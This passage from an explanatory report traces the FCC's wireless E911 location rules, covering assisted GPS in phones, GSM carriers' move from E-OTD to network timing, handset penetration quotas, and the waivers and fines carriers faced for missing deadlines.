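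T-Mobile did not abandon E-OTD until March 2003. The FCC's *T-Mobile USA, Inc. Amended Request for Limited Modification* (2002) lists the causes T-Mobile gave for its delays: late network equipment, testing problems, Nokia's system development, and local telephone companies that had not finished upgrading their databases. When it dropped the technology, T-Mobile told the FCC that vendors were unlikely to keep improving E-OTD for one remaining carrier, and also mentioned the requirement that 95 percent of its customers have location-capable phones by the end of 2005. RCR Wireless News' *T-Mobile agrees to $1.1 million fine for missing E911 deadlines* concluded that E-OTD never met the FCC's figures.

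All three carriers replaced it with time difference of arrival, which Cingular and AT&T Wireless already used on their older digital networks. The change put them under the looser network standard and meant they didn't have to replace customers' phones, but they had to equip towers instead. Settlements with the FCC committed each carrier to a schedule that began with 1,000 sites and rose to as many as 8,000. By June 2003 AT&T Wireless had equipped more than 3,000 GSM sites.

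The replacement was largely untried on GSM. Urgent Communications' *E911* described Cingular's best evidence, a two-day test in Wilmington, Delaware, in October 2002. Of 1,529 calls, some from moving vehicles or inside buildings, 67 percent were located to within 47.1 meters and 95 percent to within 112.2 meters. Those results would have met even the handset standard. GSM signals also occupy a wider band than the older analog ones, which makes them easier to time. But one test around a mid-sized city could not show whether the method would be accurate enough in rural areas, the concern that had led Cingular to drop E-OTD. In their 2003 settlements, Cingular and T-Mobile both said they were relying on vendors' assurances that the new method would comply. The FCC's *In the Matter of T-Mobile USA, Inc* (2003) adds that T-Mobile had not yet fully validated it on its own network.

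### The 2011 order and the standard that stayed

By 2011 the two groups of carriers were using increasingly similar methods. Sprint and Verizon supplemented GPS with measurements from their networks, while AT&T and T-Mobile were moving to phones with assisted GPS. Almost all second- and third-generation phones shipped in 2010 contained GPS chips. In *Interconnected VoIP Service; Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2011), the FCC considered whether there was still a reason to have two standards.

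APCO, NENA and Verizon favored a single standard, and Verizon called it unacceptable to treat wireless users differently. AT&T, Sprint Nextel and T-Mobile answered that one was not yet technically or economically feasible. T-Mobile argued that the 2010 rules were already leading carriers to assisted GPS and that replacing phones a second time would add cost without a clear benefit.

As a compromise, the FCC required any company launching a new, stand-alone network after the order took effect in November 2011 to meet the handset standard, whatever technology it used. Existing carriers could keep the looser standard through the eight-year schedule that ended in January 2019, after which the FCC intended to retire that standard on a date it would choose later. The duty on new networks did not cover upgrades or expansions of existing ones, so it did not affect the large carriers. For newcomers,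 it corrected an oddity of the 1999 rule, which had made the required accuracy depend on where a carrier put the equipment.

In the order, the FCC also changed course on testing. A year earlier it had decided that, after the first test, it would monitor accuracy through the uncertainty estimates sent with calls. NENA objected that these estimates could not replace testing, while T-Mobile argued that performance usually improved with time. The FCC sided with NENA and concluded that carriers should test periodically and share the results. This was the right decision, since the FCC admitted it lacked the data to judge whether its rules were working. But it left the procedure and timetable to an advisory committee, and the only rule text it adopted in the order was the duty on new networks.

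The FCC never added the retirement date to the rule. In August 2026 the eCFR still contained the looser network standard, although the exclusion for places without three visible towers had lapsed in January 2019. The FCC had meanwhile tightened the requirement through its 2015 rules, which applied to every carrier, whatever its method. Carriers had to provide either a position within 50 meters or a dispatchable location (a street address plus details such as the apartment) for a share of 911 calls that rose to 80 percent after six years, with possible extensions for smaller carriers. The old standard can still matter locally because it applies in each county or call center territory, while the newer percentages cover all of a carrier's 911 calls.

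## Handset-based location and assisted GPS

A carrier that puts location equipment in the phone avoids most of the work at its towers, but it cannot locate customers who keep their old phones. The 1996 rule therefore excluded GPS in practice, because it required carriers to locate every 911 call starting on a fixed date.

The FCC had signaled in December 1997 that it would consider proposals to phase in handset methods, and some carriers applied for waivers. In June 1999 it brought vendors of both kinds of equipment, phone makers, carriers and public safety groups to a technical roundtable. That September it changed the rule for all carriers and dismissed the waiver requests as no longer necessary.

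### What carriers gave in return for a phase-in

The 1999 order let carriers introduce location-capable phones gradually, as customers bought new ones. Some callers would therefore wait longer for Phase II, so the FCC attached conditions. The new phones had to locate 67 percent of calls to within 50 meters, compared with 100 meters for network equipment. Carriers had to start selling them by March 1, 2001, seven months before the Phase II deadline, whether or not any call center had asked for the service.

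The duty to sell location-capable phones without waiting for a request was a significant change, because carriers otherwise had no Phase II obligations until a call center was ready. Phones take years to reach most customers, so a carrier that waited for a request would have had few capable phones in use when the service began. A carrier that chose GPS therefore had to change its products nationwide, while one that chose network equipment could still wait for a request.

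The order also set a faster local schedule. Within six months of a call center's request, or by October 2001 if that was later, every new phone activated in its area had to be location-capable. Sprint objected that it would have to track requests from thousands of call centers and match them to customers' billing addresses. It said the only safe course would be to sell nothing but GPS phones nationwide. In August 2000 the FCC agreed that the local schedule was difficult, if not impossible, to follow, and removed it. It also postponed the start of sales to October 1, 2001. Carriers thus kept the phase-in but no longer had to begin early, which had been one of its conditions.

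### Four unknowns, four satellites

Each GPS satellite broadcasts a repeating code along with data on the time and its orbit. The receiver generates a copy of the code and shifts it until it matches the incoming signal. The shift and the data together show how long the signal took to arrive, and multiplying that time by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite.

The satellites carry atomic clocks, but a phone's clock is much less accurate. If it is one microsecond fast, every satellite appears 300 meters farther away than it is. Engineers call this uncorrected distance a pseudorange. For a satellite at the known position (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ), the pseudorange is

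ρᵢ = √((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + c b

Here x, y and z are the receiver's coordinates, b is how far ahead its clock is, and c is the speed of light. Since x, y, z and b are unknown, the receiver needs four equations and therefore four satellites. With only three, each assumed clock error would give a different position, and a fourth measurement is needed to determine which is correct. The clock error is the same in every equation, so subtracting one pseudorange from another removes it, just as subtracting arrival times removes the unknown transmission time in network-based location.

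Until May 2000, the US government deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, limiting a receiver working alone to an accuracy of about 100 meters. After that, errors in open places often fell below 20 meters, according to Zhao's *Standardization of Mobile Phone Positioning for 3G Systems* (2002). The FCC had set its 50-meter figure while the signal was still degraded. A reference receiver at a surveyed point could offset much of the degradation by measuring the error and sending a correction.

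### Why a standard receiver did not suit a phone

Zhao, an engineer at Motorola, wrote that conventional receivers were slow to start, had trouble with weak signals and used a lot of power. A receiver that had been off needed at least 30 seconds, and sometimes minutes, to find its first position. Much of the delay came from the satellite's slow data rate. At 50 bits per second, a satellite takes 30 seconds to send the 1,500 bits that contain its orbit and clock data. The FCC's test guidelines allowed only 30 seconds for the whole process.

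Buildings can reduce the GPS signal to a hundredth of its outdoor strength or less, and a phone's small antenna makes reception worse. The receiver may then be unable to read the satellites' data. The long search for satellites also drains the battery, and a complete separate receiver would have added cost and bulk to phones that manufacturers were trying to shrink.

### How assistance data narrows the search

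Assisted GPS moves part of the receiver's work to a server in the carrier's network. The server gets its satellite data from reference receivers with a clear view of the sky. In October 2001, a week after the Phase II deadline, Qualcomm's *SnapTrack Announces Commercial Availability of SnapWARN Global Positioning Satellite Data Feed* (2001) announced a continuous feed of this kind. When someone dials 911, the system works as follows:

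- The network identifies the antenna site handling the call, which gives the phone's rough position.
- The server calculates which satellites are above that site and predicts the frequency and code timing of their signals.
- The phone receives these predictions and searches only close to them.
- The phone measures the pseudoranges. It either sends them to the server, which calculates the position, or calculates the position itself with orbit data from the server.

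The predictions greatly reduce the number of combinations of frequency and code position that the phone must try for each satellite. The GPS code has 1,023 elements, each lasting about a microsecond, and the satellite's motion can shift the signal's frequency by several thousand hertz. If an unassisted receiver divides the possible frequencies into 20 steps, it has 20,460 combinations to try. A prediction accurate to within 5 microseconds leaves about ten code positions, and a good frequency prediction leaves one or two steps, so the phone has only 10 or 20 combinations to try. Sheynblat (2001), in *Wireless Assisted GPS*, a presentation for the GPS company SnapTrack, put the gain in speed at 100 to 1,000 times.

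The rough position also resolves an ambiguity in the distance to each satellite. The code repeats every millisecond, during which light travels 300 kilometers, so matching the code alone leaves the distance uncertain by multiples of 300 kilometers. If the phone is within a few kilometers of a known antenna site, only one multiple is plausible.

A phone with fewer combinations to try can spend longer on each, which lets it detect weaker signals. Normally it can add up the signal for only 20 milliseconds at a time, because the next data bit may reverse the signal and cancel what the phone has collected. If the server sends the expected bits in advance, the phone can undo the reversals and keep adding. Sheynblat estimated that this roughly doubled sensitivity.

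Either the server or the phone can calculate the position. If the server does it, the phone needs less memory and processing power, but the timing predictions expire after a few minutes. A phone that calculates its own position uses orbit data, which remain usable for two to four hours, so it is better suited to continuous navigation.

### SnapTrack, Qualcomm and the phone chip

SnapTrack had been working on assisted GPS since the mid-1990s, with investment from Motorola and Texas Instruments. Its software ran on the signal processor already in a digital phone and needed few other parts. The company expected the technology to add $5 to $10 to the cost of each phone in high volume, according to RCR Wireless' *7 CARRIERS TEST SNAPTRACK SOLUTION*. Its chief executive, Steve Poizner, argued that carriers would avoid the large initial expense of refitting every cell site, and that their costs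 would fall as silicon became cheaper.

Poizner also answered critics who said that GPS would neglect existing customers, arguing that carriers had an installed base of users, not of phones. SnapTrack said the industry expected 71 million subscribers by the end of the year and had shipped more than 80 million phones in four years. Those figures suggest that most phones in use were fairly new. But much of the demand had come from new subscribers, since the industry had only 33.8 million subscribers at the end of 1995. Once growth slowed, the switch to GPS phones would depend on existing customers replacing phones that still worked.

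In January 2000 Qualcomm (2000) announced that it would buy SnapTrack for $1 billion in stock. The purchase brought it nearly 50 patents, issued or pending, that it said were necessary for any commercially viable assisted GPS system. Qualcomm had an interest in making that claim, but Motorola, Texas Instruments and others had already agreed to pay royalties. Qualcomm promised a low-cost way to meet the FCC's requirement and expected to sell commercial services such as directions. In Japan, NTT DoCoMo was already using SnapTrack's system for navigation.

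Qualcomm combined SnapTrack's technology with its own in gpsOne, which it built into the modem chips that CDMA phones needed anyway. A phone still required a GPS antenna and some radio parts, but not a complete second receiver. By January 2001, Qualcomm had sent samples of one such chip, the MSM3300, to phone makers (Qualcomm, 2001). It later claimed, without giving figures, that integration kept the added cost low and hardly affected a phone's size, weight or battery life (Qualcomm, 2002). By August 2007, it had put gpsOne into most of its modem chipsets (Qualcomm, 2007).

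When the integrated chips arrived, the largest phone makers, Nokia, Motorola and Ericsson, apparently did not plan to develop GPS phones until carriers placed firm orders, and they might then need 18 months to deliver. The FCC refused to delay the rule that long. It wrote that it had never meant to give carriers an "entitlement" to use handset methods, and that other manufacturers might have GPS phones sooner. Other manufacturers did have GPS phones sooner for CDMA networks. Sprint began selling a Samsung phone with GPS in October 2001, and Verizon Wireless also launched a Samsung model.

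### Why CDMA carriers chose GPS

CDMA carriers had a supplier for assisted GPS, and they also had a technical reason to choose it. Their towers already ran on GPS time, and a phone had to synchronize with them to make a call. The phone's clock was late only by the time the signal took to travel from the tower, about 10 microseconds at 3 kilometers. The server could therefore give the phone a narrow range of code positions to search. GSM towers were not synchronized to GPS time, and providing equally precise timing required extra receivers in the field.

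Network signals could also replace missing satellite measurements. RCR Wireless' *Qualcomm shells out $1B for SnapTrack* reported that gpsOne combined satellite measurements with information from the CDMA network. Because the towers kept GPS time, the phone could measure their signals much as it measured a satellite's. If tall buildings left only three satellites in view, a tower could supply the fourth measurement.

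Network-based location was difficult on CDMA because a phone's signal was hard to receive at more than one tower. Before the FCC changed the rule, seven CDMA carriers had formed a group to test SnapTrack's system. They included Sprint, AirTouch and GTE Wireless, the latter two of which later became part of Verizon Wireless.

Assisted GPS could also work on GSM, as SnapTrack showed in European trials, but American GSM carriers had no assured supply of phones with GPS. Qualcomm told the FCC that another manufacturer intended to have a chip ready in time for such phones to appear by the third quarter of 2001, but the FCC noted that Qualcomm had provided no evidence. The FCC approved VoiceStream's E-OTD plan partly because E-OTD might be the only method available for GSM in the near future.

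### Early field tests

The main evidence for assisted GPS came from the company selling it. In January 2001 Sheynblat presented results from several countries:

| Place | Setting | Error | Attempts that produced a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | Open ground | 4 m | Not given |
| London | Hyde Park | 9 m | 100% |
| Tokyo | Dense city | 18 m | Not given |
| Tampa | First floor of a two-story house | 20 m | Not given |
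| Paris | Inside a restaurant | 32 m | 98.1% |
| Madrid | Dense city, at a church | 38 m | 99.5% |
| Paris | Inside a hotel | 40 m | 68.7% |
| San Francisco | 25 m inside a parking garage | 45 m | Not given |
| Washington, D.C. | Alley | 50 m | Not given |

These results are good for such difficult places, and SnapTrack described the European ones as independently audited. But Sheynblat gave a single error for each site without saying whether it was an average or a percentile, so we cannot tell from the figures whether the system met the FCC's standard. In the Paris hotel, the system produced no position in almost a third of attempts. If all of a carrier's calls had failed at that rate, it would have missed the requirement to locate 95 percent of calls to within 150 meters, however accurate the other positions were.

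SnapTrack and the carrier U S West Wireless also tested the system with Denver's 911 call center. RCR Wireless' *SNAPTRACK STAGES DEMO OF LOCATION SYSTEM* reported errors of 13 meters in the open, 32 meters inside a three-story house and 34 meters on a downtown street. For the call in the open, the testers estimated that Phase I would have been 1,200 meters off. SnapTrack had made 550 test calls by then and obtained reliable positions 89 percent of the time in a high-rise, 94 percent inside a masonry office building and 100 percent elsewhere.

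A later, much larger trial in Tampa included more than 8,000 calls on the GTE Wireless and Sprint networks and used prototype phones from Motorola and Samsung. SnapTrack said the results exceeded the FCC's requirements, but RCR Wireless' *CDMA SUPPORTERS TEST SNAPTRACK* gave no accuracy figures. In November 2000, Qualcomm located people standing, walking and driving in San Diego to within about 10 meters, though this was a public demonstration (Qualcomm, 2000).

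The King County trial, which influenced the FCC's choice of 50 meters, is easier to compare with the rule. Between June and November 1998, Integrated Data Communications worked with the county's 911 office and located 74 percent of calls to within 45.7 meters. The company described the trial as a study of stand-alone GPS, so the result did not depend on SnapTrack's assistance technology.

Phone makers and many carriers still doubted that GPS would work well enough indoors and between tall buildings. The FCC replied that the standard left out the worst 5 percent of calls, and that nobody had shown difficult places produced more than 5 percent. It cited VoiceStream's data from five major markets, where urban areas of all kinds accounted for only 1 to 6 percent of mobile 911 calls. That was a reasonable answer to the concern about tall buildings, but the figures did not measure how many people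 called from indoors in the suburbs.

In *A Report on Technical and Operational Issues*, an inquiry for the FCC, Hatfield found that by 2002 no real disagreement remained about whether locating mobile callers was technically feasible. He was more concerned about connecting the new systems to outdated 911 networks and about the lack of standard accuracy tests.

### Callers without a capable phone

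A GPS phone could not deliver a Phase II location until the carrier had upgraded its network and the call center could receive the data. Sprint began selling its Samsung model before the 911 location service was available, and InternetNews' *Sprint Starts Selling e911 Phone* reported that the model would work as an ordinary phone in the meantime. Verizon Wireless planned to have its network ready by April 2002 for 65 percent of the population it served and to finish the upgrades by the second quarter of 2003.

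A roaming phone could exchange assistance data with a network only if both used compatible messages. The FCC required location-capable phones to follow industry standards that would let more than one carrier locate them. Once a call center had asked for Phase II, a carrier had to support Phase I or "other available best practice" methods for roamers and customers whose phones lacked location capability. The FCC thought this requirement might encourage carriers to add some network-based location.

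Phase I was a poor substitute because it gave only the location of the antenna site. Zhao noted that the area served by one site could have a radius of anywhere from 150 meters to more than 30 kilometers. During the phase-in, a carrier could therefore comply while most of its callers had no precise location. If 30 percent of its callers had GPS phones and the system located 80 percent of those callers to within 50 meters, the carrier would exceed the 67 percent requirement for its GPS phones, but call centers would receive positions accurate to within 50 meters for only 24 percent of all its callers.

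The FCC granted VoiceStream a waiver on the condition that, by the end of 2001, it locate 67 percent of all its 911 callers, including those with old phones, to within 1,000 meters. Carriers using GPS under the ordinary rule had no such requirement, so their customers with old phones might get only Phase I location until they bought new ones.

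## How the quotas replaced the phones in use

The timetable for GPS phones was a hardware quota that required a set share of a carrier's phones to contain location equipment by set dates. Carriers that located callers with network equipment were exempt, but for Verizon Wireless, Sprint, Nextel and the others that chose handset-based location, the outcome rule had largely become a rule about which phones their customers carried.

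### The 1999 and 2000 schedules

The FCC set the first quotas in September 1999 and revised them in August 2000, before any had taken effect. The FCC described both schedules in its 2000 order, along with the dates that Nokia, Motorola and Ericsson had proposed:

| Requirement | 1999 schedule | 2000 revision | Manufacturers' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start selling location-capable phones | March 1, 2001 | October 1, 2001 | April 1, 2002 |
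| 25% of new phones | – | December 31, 2001 | April 1, 2003 |
| 50% of new phones | October 1, 2001 | June 30, 2002 | April 1, 2004 |
| 95% of new digital phones | October 1, 2002 | – | – |
| All new phones (2000 revision: digital only) | Only where a call center had asked for Phase II | December 31, 2002 | April 1, 2005 |
| Phones in use | "Reasonable efforts" to reach 100% by the end of 2004, or two years after a call center's request if later | 95% by December 31, 2005 | "Reasonable efforts" by a date to be set |

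The revision postponed the dates but made the final duty stricter. Under the 1999 rule, a carrier had to make "reasonable efforts" to replace its customers' old phones, and only after a call center had asked for Phase II. Carriers complained that they could not tell how much effort was enough. Sprint added that if the phrase meant discounts on phones or service, the FCC might lack the authority to require them, and doing so might take property without compensation. The FCC replaced the phrase with a quota of 95 percent of all subscribers' phones, which applied whether or not any call center had made a request. This made the requirement clear, but it also made carriers responsible for whether their customers bought new phones.

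The FCC also raised the final sales quota from 95 percent of new digital phones to all of them, because the exempt 5 percent might stay in use for years. If 5 percent of new phones had always lacked location equipment, the share of phones in use that had it could have approached 95 percent but never passed it.

Sprint had proposed a looser arrangement, in which it would use software to locate most phones and offer GPS phones to customers who wanted greater accuracy. The FCC refused, partly because Sprint had not committed to any accuracy figure. The FCC also wrote that the rules did not treat accuracy as "a product of customer choice", and it worried that call centers would receive inaccurate locations indefinitely if few people chose GPS.

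### Counting sales and counting phones in use

A penetration requirement differs from a sales quota because it covers all the phones customers carry, not just the ones they buy in a given period. For the sales quota, the FCC counted only the first activation of a newly bought phone, meaning its first connection to a carrier's service. Customers could keep an old phone, take it to another carrier or buy a refurbished one without affecting the carrier's sales figures. But all those phones counted against the carrier under the penetration requirement at the end of 2005.

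A carrier can meet a sales quota by changing which phones it stocks, if manufacturers supply them. But a sales quota doesn't replace products already sold, whether phones or AI chips. To meet the penetration requirement, carriers had to get people to give up phones that still worked.

Neither quota measured how many callers a call center could locate. When Verizon Wireless announced in May 2006 that more than 95 percent of its customers' phones were location-capable, only about a third of the country's 6,700 call centers had Phase II service from the company.

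The location equipment in the phones had to work. On July 18, 2004, a software defect disabled GPS in about 4.7 million Motorola phones on Nextel's network. According to Nextel's *Notice of Ex Parte Presentation* (2005), a letter to the FCC, this cut the carrier's share of location-capable phones to zero. Nextel and Motorola mailed repair kits containing a disc and a cable to 2.14 million customers, and by July 2005 the share was back to about 50 percent.

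Motorola argued that the unrepaired phones should count toward the 95 percent because they contained GPS and their owners could restore it. But in *Request for Waiver of Location-Capable Handset Penetration Deadline by Sprint Nextel Corporation* (2007), the FCC held the merged company to the lower figure, which excluded those phones. This was the sensible reading, because a GPS receiver that cannot report a position does not help a dispatcher.

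### How fast customers had to replace their phones

Under the 2000 schedule, carriers had three years between the date when all new digital phones had to be location-capable and the date when 95 percent of phones in use had to be. Suppose customers replace a fixed share r of the remaining old phones each year. A share 1 − r is left after one year and (1 − r)² after two. After three years,

old share = (1 − r)³

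If every phone is old at the start and customers replace a share r of the remaining old phones each year, reducing old phones to 5 percent in three years requires (1 − r)³ = 0.05, or r of about 63 percent. At 50 percent a year, one phone in eight would still be old after three years, and reaching 5 percent would take about 4.3 years (log 0.05 / log 0.5).

Carriers had some help. The quotas for 2001 and 2002 meant that some customers already had capable phones when the three years began. Subscriber growth helped too, since a new customer who buys a GPS phone increases the total without adding an old phone. If a share s of phones is old at the start and the number of subscribers grows by a fraction g each year, then

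old share = s × ((1 − r) / (1 + g))³

If a quarter of phones are already capable and the carrier grows by 10 percent a year, the necessary replacement rate falls from 63 to about 55 percent.

Some carriers had less than three years between the deadline for new phones and the deadline for phones in use. Nextel's network used a Motorola technology for which no GPS phone existed until October 2002. The FCC therefore gave Nextel until December 1, 2004 to make all its new phones location-capable, but kept the 2005 deadline for phones in use, which left 13 months between the two. The FCC also gave mid-sized carriers later sales dates without extending their final deadline. In December 2002, Sprint asked the FCC for six more months to meet the requirement that all its new phones be location-capable.

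### Why the last old phones were the hardest to replace

The formula assumes that every old phone is equally likely to be replaced, which makes the deadline look easier to meet than it was. In 2005, carriers' trade groups told the FCC that about 15 percent of customers did not upgrade within the usual 18 to 24 months. If the other 85 percent upgraded within two years, the equivalent fixed rate is about 61 percent a year, close to what the deadline required. But the customers who had not upgraded were probably the least interested in new phones.

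Suppose 85 percent of customers replace old phones at a rate of 70 percent a year and the other 15 percent at only 20 percent. Together they replace 62.5 percent of the phones in the first year, almost the required rate. After three years, about 10 percent of phones are still old, and roughly three-quarters of those belong to the slow group. The share of old phones falls to 5 percent after about five years.

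Once every new phone had GPS, ordinary purchases could therefore replace most of the phones in use. The penetration requirement mattered mainly for the last 10 or 15 percent, whose owners the carriers had to persuade to switch. In a 1999 order, the FCC said it expected "normal handset turnover and growth" to spread the new phones quickly. It told carriers to take further steps if turnover was too slow, and suggested rebates, trade-in allowances, phone exchanges or lower rates for customers with capable phones.

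Sprint Nextel, formed by a merger in August 2005, said the FCC had overestimated churn, the rate at which customers leave a carrier. Churn speeds up replacement because people often get a new phone when they change carriers. The company said its better service had kept customers from leaving, which slowed its progress toward the quota. The FCC replied that low churn was a reason for the company to try harder.

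Some customers kept their old phones because they did not want to re-enter their contacts, learn new features or buy new accessories, and others because they hardly used the phone. Even when Nextel offered certain large customers free replacements for 37,000 phones, they requested only 3,095, or about 8 percent.

According to the FCC's *Joint Petition of CTIA and the Rural Cellular Association* (2007), the two groups argued in their petition that the "primary hurdle" was instead that customers saw little point in a location-capable phone when their local call center could not use the data. U.S. Cellular, a mid-sized carrier, reported that more than 30 percent of its customers with old phones lived in markets where fewer than a third of call centers had been upgraded. NENA doubted that this was the main reason because the carriers had listed so many others.

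NENA's doubt was justified. The FCC's *Request for a Limited Waiver of United States Cellular Corporation* (2007) quotes the carrier's admission that its marketing had made "only minor mentions" of 911 location. Sprint Nextel's advertisements had promoted GPS for navigation. Many customers had probably heard too little about the 911 feature to reject it because of their call center.

### What carriers had reached by the deadline

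The major carriers that used handset-based location all missed the deadline of December 31, 2005, and the FCC later fined three of them.

| Carrier | Location-capable share around the deadline | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Leap | 92% (January 2006) | 94.8% (April 2006) |
| Qwest | 91.2% | 92.8% (February 2006) |
| Alltel | About 85% (forecast) | – |
| U.S. Cellular | 85% (worst-case estimate) | 91.5% (March 2006) |
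| Sprint Nextel | 81.3% | 94.7% (January 2007) |
| Verizon Wireless | Below 95% | More than 95% (May 2006) |

The figures for Leap and Qwest come from the FCC's *Petition for Limited Waiver and Brief Extension of Leap Wireless International, Inc* (2007). Alltel's forecast comes from RCR Wireless News' *Alltel joins Sprint Nextel in requesting E-911 handset delay*. RCR Wireless News' *Verizon Wireless first to hit 95% for E-911 mandate* (2006) confirms that Verizon Wireless was the first handset-based carrier to reach the target.

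Sprint Nextel's result combined two very different networks. Sprint had expected to reach 95 percent on its CDMA network in time, and the FCC acknowledged that without the merger it would have been the only major handset-based carrier to comply. Nextel had expected to reach about 70 percent on its own. Sprint Nextel calculated that it would have reached 88 percent without the defect, so the defect explains only part of the combined shortfall.

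In the five months after the deadline, Sprint Nextel's share of phones without working location equipment fell from 18.7 to about 14 percent. Even counting phones repaired by software, that rate would cut the share by about half each year. At that pace, the company would have reached the target in late 2007, but it came close sooner. RCR Wireless News' *FCC fines Sprint Nextel, Alltel, U.S. Cellular over E911* quotes the company's estimate, from a statistical study in January 2007, that 94.7 percent of its phones had working location equipment.

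A carrier also had to know which phones its customers were using. Two days before the deadline, U.S. Cellular told the FCC that it did not know whether about 7 percent of its subscribers had GPS phones. It had recently discovered that more than 250,000 phones it had listed as unidentified did not comply. By April 2006 it had found a vendor's database that identified another 200,000 or so phones. Its worst-case estimate had counted every unidentified phone as lacking GPS, so part of its rise to 91.5 percent may reflect better records.

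The 95 percent requirement was demanding but not clearly impossible. Verizon Wireless, one of the largest carriers, met it only five months late, and Leap was less than a percentage point short by late April. Several carriers would probably have met a deadline at the end of 2006.

### How carriers retired old phones

Carriers mostly began with discounts. Sprint Nextel offered free or cheaper phones to customers who signed a new contract, and gave those who donated an old phone a receipt for a tax deduction. The FCC thought dropping the contract condition would have worked better. Customers with little interest in a new phone had even less reason to accept one if it came with a two-year contract.

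Smaller carriers went further:

- Leap sold only GPS phones from May 2004 and gave some long-standing customers service credits worth up to the full price of a new one. About 3,000 existing customers upgraded each month.
- Verizon Wireless Puerto Rico telephoned every customer with an old phone and offered a choice of two free replacements, a one-year contract instead of two, and 100 free minutes a month for three months.
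- Great Lakes of Iowa offered a free phone and a month's free service, and was willing to waive its two-year contract.

Verizon Wireless refused to activate or reactivate phones without GPS, including second-hand phones, which the sales quota had not covered. U.S. Cellular changed its equipment policies to remove non-compliant phones from its network. It was also prepared to redirect calls from old phones to its own staff, who would remind the customer to upgrade and offer a new phone.

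Changes in network technology had a similar effect. Qwest gave customers free or discounted GPS phones as it moved them onto Sprint's network. Great Lakes made its offer while moving customers from older systems to CDMA. The FCC pointed out that carriers had long been able to get customers to change phones when a new network required it. But those customers had to change phones to keep their service, whereas an old phone without GPS still worked.

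Forcing customers to change phones could also make emergency calls harder. In remote areas, some people used three-watt analog phones, which had a longer range than any digital phone with GPS. SouthernLINC, whose high-power phones served utilities and public safety agencies, warned that a weaker replacement could leave such users without service. Some small carriers responded by selling external antennas and signal boosters, and two planned to offer a Motorola digital phone with nearly the range of the analog ones. The FCC accepted that such customers might be reluctant to switch, but it faulted U.S. Cellular for not saying how many of its customers depended on the stronger phones or what it could do for them.

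## Waivers, missed deadlines and fines

Carriers that expected to miss a Phase II deadline could ask the FCC for a waiver, which lets a named company depart from a rule, usually with conditions attached. The FCC waived many of the early deadlines, but in 2007 it proposed fines against three carriers that had missed the final deadline.

### What a carrier had to show

Any company can ask the FCC to waive a rule for good cause. It has to show that its circumstances are special and that a waiver would serve the public interest. In August 2000 the FCC set a more demanding test for Phase II. It refused to consider broad waivers, and a request had to be specific, limited in scope and show a "clear path to full compliance". A carrier also had to:

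- describe the location methods it had considered and explain why none would comply;
- take practical steps, such as choosing a vendor and ordering equipment on time, and document them;
- use another method if its preferred one was late or inaccurate, or the closest available if none complied;
- explain any delay and propose a new schedule.

The rule stayed in force while the FCC considered a waiver request. The FCC warned carriers against running a few tests, calling the results inconclusive and installing nothing. It had refused to treat timely orders for GPS phones as compliance, but it agreed to count them in a carrier's favor when deciding on waivers and penalties.

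The FCC expected to grant few waivers because location vendors had told it that their systems were ready. Phone makers and many carriers told it that no available technology met the accuracy requirements. Because the facts were in dispute, the waiver test depended heavily on promises. A carrier could show that it had chosen a supplier and a timetable, but it often could not show that the technology would work.

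### Three requests in August 2000

VoiceStream, later T-Mobile, wanted to use E-OTD, the software method for GSM networks, even though E-OTD could not yet meet the handset standard. It made its case for a waiver in presentations and letters but never filed a formal request. Qualcomm, which owned a competing technology, argued that the FCC could not legally grant a waiver without a formal request. The FCC answered that it could grant one on its own initiative.

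VoiceStream's main argument was that GSM carriers had few alternatives. Cost mattered too. Aerial, a carrier that VoiceStream had bought, had estimated in 1999 that a combined network and handset method would cost it $5 million, compared with $41 million for network equipment. The FCC granted the waiver on these conditions:

- By the end of 2001, VoiceStream had to locate 67 percent of all callers to within 1,000 meters, whether or not a call center had asked for the service.
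- E-OTD phones had to meet the looser network standard at first. New ones had to meet the handset standard from October 2003.
- All new phones had to have E-OTD by March 31, 2002, nine months before other carriers had to reach 100 percent.
- VoiceStream had to report its test results every six months and adopt another method if E-OTD fell short.

The 1,000-meter condition helped people with old phones, but less than VoiceStream suggested. The company said its interim method would reduce the area responders had to search from about 14 square kilometers to between half and one square kilometer. A circle with a radius of 1,000 meters covers about 3.1 square kilometers, so the FCC's requirement guaranteed a much smaller improvement, and only for two-thirds of calls.

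Commissioners Susan Ness and Gloria Tristani dissented from this part of the order. They wanted public comment on the details first, and doubted that E-OTD would reach the standard or that it was the only option for GSM. They also feared that other carriers would focus on getting waivers instead of installing equipment. Chairman William Kennard replied that the public had debated the request and that time was short. He added that VoiceStream would lose the waiver if it broke the conditions.

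The FCC refused Sprint a waiver for its software plan because the company had offered neither an accuracy figure nor a date for full compliance. VoiceStream had offered both, although its figure for 2003 was only a forecast. The refusal did Sprint little harm, because it could buy GPS phones for its CDMA network in time for the deadline. VoiceStream's method never met the accuracy standard.

In June 2000, U.S. Cellular asked the FCC for a six-month extension of every Phase II deadline for all rural carriers, renewable until GPS phones were widely available. It submitted an email from Ericsson calling the timetable very difficult and one from Audiovox saying it did not expect to have a GPS phone before October 2001. U.S. Cellular also estimated that TruePosition's network equipment would cost about $90 million for its more than 2,500 antenna sites, or roughly $36,000 per site.

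The FCC did not dispute the estimate, but it pointed out that other vendors might be cheaper and that the cost would be spread over time as call centers made requests. It refused the extension as too broad, partly because U.S. Cellular had not defined "rural carrier". The evidence was weak because two manufacturers' doubts did not show that nobody could supply the phones.

### The plans of October 2001

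The FCC voted on the national carriers' requests on October 2, 2001, one day after the deadline for starting Phase II. It approved individual plans for carriers that together served more than 75 percent of American mobile subscribers. The plans required quarterly progress reports and left the final deadline of December 31, 2005 unchanged.

AT&T Wireless and Cingular both asked to use E-OTD on their GSM networks, and the FCC gave them until October 2003 to meet the handset standard. As Ness and Tristani had feared, AT&T Wireless cited VoiceStream's waiver as a precedent. In *Request for Waiver by AT&T Wireless Services, Inc* (2001), the FCC accepted the company's further argument that, because its network was new, it could give every GSM customer a phone with E-OTD from the first day and would have no old phones to replace.

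APCO and NENA objected that nobody could be sure E-OTD would ever reach 50 meters, and that AT&T Wireless had not shown it could switch to another method immediately if E-OTD failed. The FCC replied that this "may not become a problem" because the company expected accuracy to improve. That answer was weak because it relied on the optimism of the carrier asking for the waiver, and a year later AT&T Wireless was changing technology.

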